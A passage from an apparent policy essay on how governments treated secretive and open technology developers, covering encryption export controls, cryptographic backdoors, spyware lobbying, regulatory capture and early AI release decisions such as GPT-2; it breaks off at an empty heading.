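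A 40-bit key could therefore keep out a casual snoop but not an intelligence agency with specialised hardware. The NSA did not publish what it could break, but outsiders soon showed how weak the permitted products were. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French student, broke a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The machine could test about 90 billion keys a second.

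### PGP and the printed source code

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Boulder, Colorado, spent six months writing Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that let people encrypt their email on ordinary home computers. Stay (1997), in *Cryptic Controversy*, attributes PGP to his opposition to early proposals for key escrow, a system in which someone other than the user keeps a copy of the key so that the police can obtain it. Zimmermann released PGP for free in 1991, and a friend soon put it on the internet.

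PGP encrypts the text with a fast single-key cipher, then uses RSA to send the key safely to the recipient. Stay credits the first release with giving the public military-grade cryptography, but Zimmermann's own cipher in that version turned out to be weak. In 1992 he and programmers in several other countries replaced it with a Swiss cipher that had a 128-bit key. Human rights workers used PGP to protect their sources, and criminals used it to hide records of drug deals.

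In 1993 a federal grand jury in San Jose began investigating whether the program's spread abroad had broken the arms export law. The maximum penalty was ten years in prison or a fine of $1 million. When Zimmermann returned from a speaking trip to Europe in November 1994, a customs agent at Dulles airport, near Washington, searched his luggage and questioned him at length.

Zimmermann had not put the program on the internet himself, and it was unclear whether doing so was a crime. Many software developers thought the rules treated software as technical data, which needed no licence once it was in the public domain. Stay explains that, on the other reading, the munitions list named cryptographic software specifically, and anything on the list needed a licence even if it was already public.

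The export rules restricted print less than software, so in 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. Zimmermann's company did the same in 1997 with a new version, whose code filled more than 6,000 pages. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and turned them back into a working program.

Prosecutors closed the investigation of Zimmermann in January 1996 without bringing charges or explaining why. To convict him, they would have had to prove that he was responsible for his friend's upload, and a conviction would not have recovered the copies already distributed. Losing in court could have weakened the export rules.

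Zimmermann's case is the clearest example of officials pursuing a developer for giving a capability away, but publication may not have been the only cause. RSA Data Security, which held the exclusive licence to MIT's patent on RSA, accused him of using the method without permission, and its complaint reportedly drew the customs service's attention to him. The two sides later settled the dispute through a licence for PGP's distributors.

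### Bernstein's lawsuit

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, an encryption method, as an academic paper and as source code. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

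A federal district judge in California ruled for Bernstein three times. In 1996 she held that source code is speech. She later held that the arms export licensing rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American courts rarely accept. In August 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the new Commerce Department rules and barred the government from enforcing them against Bernstein, but the order did not take effect while the government appealed.

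In May 1999 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, upheld her decision by two votes to one. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, so code used in that way is expression, even though a computer can also run it. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export was inconsistent with national security and foreign policy interests, a standard that the majority called "little better than no constraint at all". The scheme also lacked three safeguards that the Supreme Court had required of censors since 1965: a firm deadline for a decision, prompt review by a court, and a duty on the government to go to court and justify the restriction.

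The dissenting judge thought source code was closer to conduct than to speech, since most people use encryption software to protect their messages rather than to exchange ideas. He added that the rules left scholars free to print the same code in articles. The majority did not say that all software is speech or decide whether machine-readable object code counts as expression, but its ruling covered object code because the judges could not separate that part of the regulations from the rest.

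In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government relaxed its rules before that hearing, and in February 2000 the Commerce Department told Bernstein that he could post his code. He also challenged the revised rules, but in 2003 the judge dismissed the case because the government was not threatening to enforce them against him. No higher court settled the questions he had raised.

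Other courts disagreed with each other. Phil Karn, an engineer, obtained permission to export a book containing encryption code but not a diskette with the same code on it. A judge in Washington upheld the distinction in 1996. The ruling did not depend on whether the distinction made sense, because the judge treated the spread of encryption as a question of foreign policy and declined to examine Karn's argument that foreigners already had these ciphers. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, learned that he could export a textbook chapter containing code but needed a licence to put programs on his website. He lost his court challenge in 1998. In an opinion that still stands, the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in April 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code but that national security might still justify regulating it.

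### The Clipper chip

The government was also promoting encryption that it could read. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt communications on telephones and other equipment using a secret NSA cipher with an 80-bit key. Each chip had its own built-in key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. They would combine the halves when investigators obtained legal authority for a wiretap.

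The Clipper plan began with a closed commercial product, a telephone scrambler with a 56-bit cipher that AT&T had intended to sell. Officials worried that criminals would buy it and persuaded the company to use Clipper instead. AT&T was not giving away source code, so the episode suggests that the government feared widespread use of strong encryption more than publication.

The administration kept the cipher secret but let five outside experts examine it. In 1993 they reported that they had found no significant weakness. Their report did little to reassure the public, since civil liberties groups objected more to the stored keys than to the quality of the cipher. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the access mechanism. Each transmission carried a block of data that let investigators identify the chip and recover the key, and a 16-bit checksum was meant to stop users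 from tampering with the block. Since 16 bits allow only 65,536 values, a user could try false blocks until the chip accepted one, which took about 42 minutes on average, and then talk without giving the police a usable key.

Few people outside government bought Clipper devices, and officials moved on to key recovery, in which private companies could hold the spare keys. The NSA published Clipper's cipher in 1998. In this case the government was the secretive developer, and public distrust and a published flaw helped defeat its product.

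### Why the controls fell

President Clinton's transfer of commercial encryption to the Commerce Department in late 1996 was partly a bargain over key recovery. A company could export 56-bit products for two years if it promised to develop a system with recoverable keys, and products that already had such a system could use keys of any length. The Justice Department gained a vote on export policy. Clinton's order also said the government controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity" rather than its value as information, which looks like a response to the first Bernstein ruling.

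In 1998 the administration dropped the promise as a condition for 56-bit exports. In September 1999 it announced that companies could sell products with keys of any length to most foreign customers after a technical review, and it issued the rules in January 2000. The rules also let people put encryption source code on the internet without a review if they sent the government a copy or the web address.

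Court losses best explain one part of this retreat, the generous treatment of published source code in January 2000. Bernstein's supporters often credit the courts with the retreat as a whole, and the 1999 announcement did come four months after the appeal ruling. But the government had already relaxed its controls twice, and it had won in the lower courts against Karn and Junger. The Bernstein ruling was also about source code, whereas most of the reform concerned finished commercial products.

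Foreign competition explains more of the government's decision to relax export controls on encryption. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in 1999. A customer in Germany who could not buy strong encryption from an American firm could buy it elsewhere, so the controls cost American companies sales without keeping the technology from foreigners. The 1996 order had exempted encryption from the usual rules on foreign availability, so the law did not oblige officials to accept this argument, and it needed political support to succeed.

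The software industry supplied that support. A House bill to loosen the controls attracted 258 co-sponsors, well over half the chamber, according to the Congressional Research Service. Two committees dealing with defence and intelligence wrote much stricter versions, and the administration opposed the original, so its passage was far from certain. But the administration granted much of what the industry wanted, and Congress took no further action on the bill. Lobbying was probably the main cause of the relaxation, and the lobbyists' best argument was that encryption products were available abroad. The 1998 code-breaking machine also helped, by making it hard to argue that the 56-bit limit gave businesses adequate protection.

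The experience of software companies weakens the claim that governments leave quiet developers alone. Netscape and other companies had to sell weaker versions abroad whether or not they published their code. Crypto AG, Lotus and RSA Security had smoother relations with the NSA at various times, but they had also made accommodations with it, so their discretion alone does not explain their treatment. Openness did affect the kind of pressure developers faced. Companies negotiated over key lengths, while Zimmermann, who had nothing left to negotiate with, faced a criminal investigation.

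### Whether the argument covers AI model weights

An open-weight AI model raises a similar problem. Its developer publishes the weights, or learned numbers, and anyone with enough computing power can then run or modify a copy. If the US government tried to require a licence before publication, it would probably face Bernstein's argument again.

An article in Lawfare, a website on national security law, argues that his reasoning does not apply to model weights, because people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights only instruct a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* likewise describes the free-speech objection to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, as quite weak. Michel Paradis argued the opposite in Lawfare that year, writing that language models have a clear claim to be pure speech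 because of how developers make them and what they consist of. If a court agreed, it would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest.

The comparison with object code seems to favour the sceptics, since no programmer writes weights and nobody can read them like a program. But researchers exchange and study weights to learn how models work, much as cryptographers study each other's code. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, urged lawyers to look for stronger cases. He wants them to move beyond the slogan that code is speech and find facts showing that creating, distributing and using advanced AI are forms of expression.

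A dispute over gun designs may settle part of the question. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing firearms, and New Jersey makes it a crime to distribute such files to unlicensed people in the state. In February 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against the company. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that the First Amendment can protect code but found that the company had not offered enough facts to show that its code was expressive.

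Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to hear the case, says the Third Circuit's approach conflicts with the Sixth Circuit's Junger decision. In the company's account, the Sixth Circuit treats code that communicates something as speech and considers what the code does only when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. The Third Circuit, by the same account, considers function at the outset and requires further evidence of expression before applying the First Amendment. *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in September the Supreme Court told New Jersey to respond. A developer of open weights would find it much easier to invoke the First Amendment under the Sixth Circuit's approach, but could still lose if the government showed a serious and specific danger.

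Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. The safeguards missing in Bernstein's case would be obvious candidates: a deadline, quick access to a court and a duty on the government to justify a refusal. According to Lawfare, the June 2026 order against Anthropic was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The order came in a secret letter, without warning.

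Current export rules are more lenient toward publishers than the encryption rules were. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that they exempt widely disseminated software, in keeping with free-speech values, and says Anthropic could plausibly invoke this exemption. A company that publishes its weights would have a stronger claim to it than Anthropic, whose customers can use its models but cannot download them. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the Biden administration's control on model weights also exempted published ones.

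Politics has recently worked in the same direction. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that the government left open-weight models out of its risk review, partly because of a campaign by the chip maker Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association. Some officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models, but over the alleged copying of American systems, not over publication itself. The harshest American measure against an AI model so far has been against Anthropic, which kept its model's weights private, though some critics blame the company's own public warnings for it. If officials do turn against open-weight developers, Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that Supreme Court rulings have left them only a narrow path to regulating such models.

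## The view that secrecy ends in capture or co-optation

Companies, researchers and members of Congress could fight the encryption controls because the rules were public, but they could not have fought a private understanding between the NSA and a manufacturer. When only a firm and a few officials know what a product does, the officials can offer licences, contracts or tolerance in exchange for access or a hidden weakness, and nobody outside can check what the public loses. People who hold this view therefore expect secrecy to end in a bargain more often than in a crackdown.

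Firms may capture the government, or the state may co-opt the firms. Capture usually has results that outsiders can see, such as a new licence or the end of a sanction, while co-optation may produce only a flaw inside a product that looks normal. Most of the evidence on capture concerns spyware companies, and most of the evidence on co-optation concerns makers of encryption products.

### How capture works and how to prove it

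The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) gave capture theory its modern form. Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and that it mainly serves them. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each of a few firms while costing each customer a few dollars. The firms therefore study the rule and lobby for it, while most customers never hear of it. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways mostly carried freight over distances too long for trucks to compete.

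Stigler's customers could have learned about the rule with some effort. Secrecy removes that possibility, and in 1991 the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled the consequences. In their model, a legislature regulates a monopoly without knowing its costs, so it relies on an agency to investigate. Sometimes the agency discovers that costs are low, which would let the legislature pay the firm less. If the legislature can't tell what the agency found, the firm can reward the agency for reporting that it found nothing. The firm would have no reason to do this if the legislature already knew the firm's costs.

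Capture can happen without bribery. More commonly, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), policymakers recognise their own ignorance and ask experts for help, and in AI those experts often work for the dominant companies. The paper argues that rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources all make capture more likely. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) agrees that capture need not be corrupt, but argues that technology companies may not be the main danger. It says they have seldom lobbied for rules that keep competitors out, and that an AI regulator would also face pressure from teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies whose work AI threatens.

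Firms can also exploit an agency's limited knowledge without hiding anything. In 2010, the law professor Wendy Wagner used the term "information capture" for companies sending officials more technical material than the officials or rival groups can read.

Opponents of almost any decision that pleases an industry can call it capture, so Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone alleging capture should first say what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong if the public would be better off without the regulation, and weak if the regulation still does more good than harm. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, whom *Law Proofing the Future*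 quotes, defines capture broadly as the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any form. Under that definition, nearly all successful lobbying would count as capture, including lobbying for a sensible correction such as the Wassenaar exemption for security researchers.

The stricter test is fairer, but it needs evidence about motives and contacts, which secretive firms and agencies can easily withhold. A lack of proven cases is therefore weak evidence that capture is rare.

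### Crypto AG

The Swedish engineer Boris Hagelin founded Crypto AG in Switzerland in 1952. The company sold cipher machines to governments around the world, and Swiss neutrality was part of its appeal. In February 2020 the *Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed that the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, had secretly bought the company in 1970. Crypto AG sold some governments machines with weak encryption, and the two agencies read their messages. The BND pulled out in 1993, but the CIA continued the operation.

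Most Crypto AG employees did not know who owned the firm. Hans Bühler, a sales engineer, spent nine months in custody in Iran, which accused him of spying. DW's *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm* reports an allegation that the BND paid $1 million for his release. Crypto AG dismissed him in the spring of 1993, a few months after his return, and journalists took up his story. In 1994 the Swiss federal police questioned Bühler and 20 current and former employees, directors and advisers. Only two could offer more than hearsay about manipulated machines. The police traced the firm's ownership as far as a foundation in Liechtenstein, but reported in May 1995 that they could not identify the real owners.

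The Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services (GPDel) questioned 32 current and former federal officials and others after the Crypto AG story broke. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), concluded that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that American and German agencies owned the company and that it exported weak encryption machines. The service did not inform the police. It gathered technical details so that it could read the messages too, and later kept its access only because the Americans agreed. Within the service, only the chief and one or two colleagues knew, and no defence minister learned of the arrangement until August 2019.

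European countries besides Switzerland also benefited. According to Electrospaces' *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), the intelligence agencies of Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France had cooperated since 1976 in an alliance that shared details of the weakened ciphers.

The Crypto AG case supports this view more strongly than any other. The company was tolerated for decades, the agencies got intelligence, and the ministers who were supposed to supervise the Swiss service could not question an arrangement they did not know about. The committee judged the arrangement lawful because the Swiss service took part. A foreign agency that uses a Swiss company to spy on other states without the service's participation may be committing a crime. The committee objected, however, that an operation with such large political consequences needed political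 approval, and it held the Swiss authorities partly responsible for what Crypto AG had done.

But secrecy did not attract the CIA to Crypto AG. The Americans were already working with Hagelin in the 1950s, and the secrecy about the firm's ownership and weak machines was meant to protect that partnership. The case is good evidence that secrecy sustains co-optation, but much weaker evidence that a firm's secrecy attracts it.

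Exposure brought coercive measures, mostly against companies other than Crypto AG. In December 2019, when officials already knew the story was coming, the Swiss economics ministry suspended the general export licences of Crypto AG's two successor companies. The committee thought the ministry had acted to avoid bad publicity, without a sound legal reason. In February 2020 the trade office also filed a criminal complaint over Crypto AG's past exports, although federal prosecutors had advised against it. The committee called this an attempt to escape political responsibility by leaving the matter to the courts. Some politicians wanted consequences for the officials themselves, and Swissinfo quoted Balthasar Glättli of the Green Party calling the affair "banana republic behaviour".

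The committee received assurances that Crypto AG had never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, but another Swiss manufacturer had. Electrospaces cites SRF's finding that the company was Omnisec, and that it sold weakened devices to Swiss federal agencies, the Swiss intelligence services and the bank UBS. A government that tolerates hidden weaknesses in products for foreigners may have trouble keeping them out of the products it uses itself.

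### Lotus Notes and the 24 bits

Lotus, an American subsidiary of IBM, made a similar concession openly. It wanted to sell foreigners a version of Notes, its email and document-sharing program for large organisations, with 64-bit keys, but export rules generally limited keys to 40 bits. In January 1996 it announced a compromise with the NSA. "We were desperate enough to try to negotiate a short-term, pragmatic solution," the program's developer, Ray Ozzie, said in a *Wall Street Journal* report that appears in IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996).

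Charlie Kaufman (1996), an engineer who worked on Notes, explained the method in a paper he posted online. For each message, the export version generated a random 64-bit key. It encrypted 24 of those bits with a public key that the US government had supplied, and attached the result to the message. Only the government had the matching private key, so it could recover the 24 bits at once and then had to search for only the other 40, while everyone else had to search for all 64.

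| | Keys left to search | At one million keys a second | At 90 billion keys a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA | 2^40, or 1.1 trillion | 13 days | 12 seconds |
| Everyone else | 2^64, or 18 quintillion | 585,000 years | 6.5 years |

The US government's task was easier by a factor of 2^24, or 16,777,216, as Lotus noted in its description of the product, which Cordian (1998) posted to a mailing list.

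Lotus had to keep other people from using the same shortcut. An eavesdropper could have encrypted each of the 16.8 million possible 24-bit values with the government's public key until one matched the attached field, and then searched the other 40 bits. This would have taken barely more work than the NSA's own search. Lotus therefore mixed random padding into the field before encrypting it, and sent the padding to the recipient in encrypted form. The recipient's program used the padding to rebuild the field, and refused to decrypt the message if the field was missing or wrong. A user could defeat the scheme only by altering the software at both ends, so it was harder to cheat than the Clipper chip, whose 16-bit checksum a user could beat by trial and error.

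Many foreign customers missed the announcement. In November 1997 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that Swedish users included all 349 members of parliament, 15,000 tax officials and staff of the defence department. Treese (1998) circulated a translation of the article in *The Swedes discover Lotus Notes has key escrow!* The defence department's head of data security had not known about the arrangement. Parliament's director said that nobody should hand the keys to sensitive Swedish information to the US government "or anyone else". Lotus could not say which American authorities had received the keys or what rules governed their use. The approximately 60 companies that answered a Swedish business survey absolutely opposed depositing keys in the United States.

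Kaufman thought the outrage was misplaced. In a message that Trei (1999) quoted, he wrote that the NSA's key had "never been a secret", recalling that Lotus had issued a press release and that he had described the scheme in a conference talk. Trei agreed and blamed the Swedish government for not doing its research. Kaufman also argued that the scheme left customers no more exposed to the NSA than the 40-bit product Lotus could otherwise have exported, and less exposed to everyone else.

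His arithmetic was right, but he compared the product only with weaker American ones. A Swedish ministry could have bought a European product in which no foreign government held part of the key. The security of all export customers also depended on a single private key, and anyone who stole it would have had the same advantage as the NSA in decrypting every message.

The Lotus case only partly meets the definition of co-optation because Lotus announced the bargain. The company changed its product to satisfy an intelligence agency and got an export permit in return, but the public could read the terms. The technical press had discussed the feature for almost two years before the Swedish story. This coverage did not protect users who never read it, but they could have found it, while customers of Crypto AG had nothing comparable to find. Lotus still drew suspicion despite the publicity, and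 Campbell (1999), in a study for the European Parliament, discussed the feature under a heading about "the subversion of cryptographic systems".

### RSA Security and a random-number generator

RSA Security had a record of resisting the NSA and had helped defeat the Clipper chip. Its BSafe toolkit supplied encryption to many other companies' products. In December 2013, *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* (Menn, 2013) reported, citing two sources familiar with the contract, that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make a formula called Dual_EC_DRBG the toolkit's default source of random numbers. The sum was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the previous year.

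Encryption programs need random numbers to create keys, and an attacker who can predict the numbers does not have to search for the key. Dual_EC_DRBG uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that a computer can add together and therefore multiply by whole numbers. The standard fixes two of these points, P and Q, and the generator holds a secret number s. Each round has two steps:

- The generator calculates sQ, the point Q multiplied by s, and releases most of its first coordinate as the random output.
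- It calculates sP and keeps the first coordinate as the next secret number.

Nobody can feasibly work backwards from sQ to s. But if whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ, that person can take the point sQ from the output and multiply it by d. Since d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, the result reveals the next secret number, and with it all later output. The generator holds back 16 bits of each coordinate, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities and use the next output to see which is right.

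The NSA designed the generator. In 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out that it could contain such a back door. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reports that the generator was also much slower than its competitors and produced less random numbers. In 2013, documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden convinced most cryptographers that the back door was real, although nobody has publicly shown that the NSA has the number d. The US standards institute, NIST, then advised against using the generator, and RSA passed the advice on to its customers.

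RSA denied making a secret contract to include a generator it knew was flawed. Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, published the statement with a critical commentary. RSA said that it had made the generator its default in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption, and that it had never hidden its relationship with the agency. According to the commentary, RSA probably did not know about the flaw at the start, but there was no good explanation for why it kept the generator as the default after 2007, since NIST had never recommended any particular default.

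Most of the dozen current and former employees whom Menn interviewed thought RSA had been wrong to sign, and several said that officials had misled the company. If they were right, the NSA kept the important part of the secret from RSA. The choice of default was no great secret, according to Cryptography Engineering's *The strange story of “Extended Random”*, but customers who knew about it did not know about the money. A company that accepts technical advice from an intelligence agency may thus be co-opted without realising it, which also puts customers who trust its judgment at risk.

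### NSO's campaign in Washington

Spyware makers have tried to influence governments much more openly. NSO would gain a great deal from getting off the US blacklist. In *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?*, Panagiotopoulos (2026) calculates that NSO spent at least $7.6 million on American lobbying between 2020 and 2024, and at least $190,000 in 2025. Since 2018 it has reportedly hired more than 15 lobbying, law and public relations firms. Its advisers have included a former US homeland security secretary and former American and French ambassadors.

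For years NSO got very little for its money. It failed to get a meeting with President Biden's national security adviser. In July 2022 it tried to have its listing discussed when Biden met the Israeli prime minister. On 7 November 2023, a month after the Hamas attack on Israel, it asked for an urgent meeting with the secretary of state and offered its technology for the fight against terrorists. An official told Politico that the administration was not considering any change, partly because new reports of misuse had "continued unabated", according to the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation that represents journalists suing NSO.

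President Trump's return to office did not immediately help NSO. In May 2025 its lobbyists asked to meet National Security Council officials, who refused because the company had not been open about why it wanted a meeting. That month unnamed US officials said the administration would not seek to delist NSO or rescind Biden's order on spyware, according to a report carried by *Stars and Stripes* (2025). *Haaretz* reported that approaches to Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, and from the Israeli prime minister's office also failed.

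In 2025, investors led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds bought NSO, and in November the company appointed David Friedman as executive chairman. Friedman had been Trump's ambassador to Israel and, earlier, his bankruptcy lawyer. Smalley reports in *Former Trump official named NSO Group executive chairman* that he wants to sell to US agencies. Panagiotopoulos suggests that American ownership, perhaps combined with a new American corporate structure, could make NSO's place on the Entity List redundant, since the list covers only foreign parties. But NSO still operates from Israel under the defence ministry's supervision. An American firm bought its competitor Candiru for $30 million in April 2025, reportedly to get around the restrictions, but Candiru was still on the list a year later.

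NSO also promised to be more open. In its transparency report of early 2026, it pledged to respect human rights and to make its customers do the same, but the report offered no concrete evidence of either, according to *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims*. The company advertised its participation in the Pall Mall Process, a French and British initiative on responsible use of hacking tools. Its participation consisted only of answering a public consultation, and officials from the two countries said they had never invited it.

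According to DAWN, a campaign group that opposes NSO's removal from the list, a company normally has to document that it has stopped the conduct that put it there and taken steps to prevent it from happening again. That is hard for a firm that will not name its customers. NSO remained on the list in March 2026, and there was no public report of its removal by early December.

NSO's campaign therefore does not pass Carpenter and Moss's test, because the company intended to change the policy and tried to, but the policy did not change. Its secrecy seems to have hurt it at the National Security Council and made its promises of reform hard to believe. Hacking Team's private appeals to Italian officials in 2014 come closer to capture, because the ministry relaxed its control a few months later. However, EU-wide rules that arrived in the meantime could also explain that change.

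### The end of the Intellexa sanctions

One American decision did favor the spyware industry. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa, the group behind the Predator spyware. It had sanctioned companies and people behind Predator in March 2024, saying the spyware had been used to spy on US officials, journalists and policy experts. The Record called the December decision a stark reversal of the Biden administration's policy.

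A US official told Reuters that the three had petitioned for reconsideration and had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa. Sanctions are supposed to change behaviour, so that would be a normal reason to lift them. But the Treasury did not publish the evidence, and digital rights advocates asked to see it. On the stricter test, policy clearly moved in the industry's favour, but the public cannot judge whether the change went against the public interest or whether lobbying contributed to it.

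Disclosure rules rarely fill such gaps. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *How Little We Know About Spyware Makers' Government Ties*, explains that lobbyists for a foreign company can often register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act instead of the stricter law on foreign agents. They then report their fees and general subjects but not whom they met. Such filings show that Paragon, another spyware firm of Israeli origin, spent at least $380,000 on Washington lobbyists from 2023 to 2025. Paragon presented itself as an ethical supplier and won a $2 million contract with the US immigration enforcement agency in 2024. The filings don't show whether the lobbying or the product helped Paragon win the contract.

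### What AI policy experts report

Direct evidence on AI is thinner. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about what capture would look like and how companies might bring it about. The experts mostly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals too heavily over others. They most often mentioned these channels:

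| Channel of influence | Experts who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Setting the policy agenda | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information that reaches officials | 9 |
| Deference to the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Managing information is the channel closest to secrecy, and about half of the experts mentioned it. The two most common channels can operate openly, which suggests that an AI company could capture a regulator while disclosing a good deal, for example by persuading officials which risks matter most. But the sample was small, and the interviews recorded what experts believed about influence. They did not trace any particular rule to a company's actions, which Carpenter and Moss would require as evidence of capture. Wei and his colleagues recommended more technical expertise within government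 and civil society, independent funding for research, and stronger transparency and ethics rules.

### When cooperation has to be confidential

Defenders of security agencies object that this view treats ordinary cooperation as a conspiracy. A company may need to warn the government about a flaw before a fix is ready, when publishing the warning would help attackers. Police cannot announce whose phone they are tapping. An agency may know about a danger that it cannot explain in public.

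The cipher that IBM developed with the NSA's advice in the 1970s supports them. Critics long suspected that the agency had weakened the cipher's internal design. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful new way of attacking ciphers, and IBM's cipher resisted it unusually well. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained in 1994 that the team had known about the attack since 1974 and had designed the cipher to withstand it. The team kept quiet after talking to the NSA, because publication would have revealed the technique to others. Confidential cooperation had therefore made the cipher stronger. Yet its short key was still a real weakness, and outsiders waited about 16 years to learn that their suspicions about the internal design were wrong.

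A legitimate purpose is not enough to rule out co-optation. The Swiss committee thought that the Crypto AG operation had produced useful intelligence, but still concluded that officials had kept it from people who should have known. It is fairer to judge a confidential arrangement by whether anyone independent of the firm and the agency can examine it, and whether the firm is deceiving its customers. Crypto AG's business depended on deceiving customers about their security, while the design of IBM's cipher did not require it.

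Secrecy can also leave the agency that buys the software ignorant about it, as Poland's anti-corruption bureau was about Pegasus. Amnesty International told Starks it had documented that Intellexa had remote access to its customers' systems. Officials who buy such a product cannot reliably vouch for it.

The Swiss committee wanted a political assessment before any future operation of this kind, covering the consequences for the country and for employees who might be affected. Independent oversight works only if the agency answers truthfully, and nobody mentioned Crypto AG to the committee on two occasions when cryptology came up. In 2007 the committee received a fact sheet stating that many manufacturers deliberately built weaknesses into encryption devices for certain customers, and that the United States and some allies were behind the practice. It held another hearing on cryptology in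 2009.

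## The view that capability and politics decide: AI labs from 2019 to 2025

People who hold the fourth view think governments react to what a product can do, whom it has hurt, how it affects rivalry with other states, and who is in power. They think secrecy can delay the reaction but has little effect on how harsh it is. Switzerland's intelligence service tolerated Crypto AG because the company's weak machines were useful to the service, and people who hold this view would look for little further explanation.

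The early AI labs are the best evidence for this view. Between 2019 and 2023, OpenAI disclosed less and less about how it built its most capable models, and everyone could see that it was withholding something. American officials invited its executives to hearings, asked it and its competitors for promises, and required some reports for a little over a year. None of this amounted to a crackdown, which suggests that visible secrecy does not reliably provoke one.

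### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI, a research company in San Francisco, announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text and can therefore write text of its own. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned from 8 million web pages. OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

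In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others or automate spam. It called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. Knowing that other researchers could reproduce the model, it mainly hoped to gain time for discussion. It also urged governments to consider monitoring the spread of AI more systematically and measuring its progress. In May it published a version with 345 million parameters and began sharing the two larger ones privately with partners in AI and security research.

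In June the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, videos or recordings. Clark (2019), OpenAI's policy director, explained the company's GPT-2 decision in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*. In tests before the release, a prompt written like a news report had made the model more likely to produce text that read like news. The company worried about propaganda, but did not know how to gather systematic evidence of the threat or weigh the threat against the model's value to science. Clark suspected that the technology would eventually need large-scale regulation. For the time being he wanted better information, since "a prerequisite to rapid response is knowing about the thing you're responding to".

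No prosecution, licence requirement or ban followed. There was little to punish, because OpenAI found no malicious uses of the versions it had released, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. A ban would also have come too late, since OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. OpenAI released the full model itself that November.

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) notes that OpenAI broke with the field's customs twice, first by delaying GPT-2 and a year later by not releasing GPT-3 at all. The company instead sold online access to GPT-3, so customers could use the model without having a copy. By then secrecy also helped OpenAI commercially, which made it harder for outsiders to judge how much of it served safety.

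### GPT-4 and the Senate hearing

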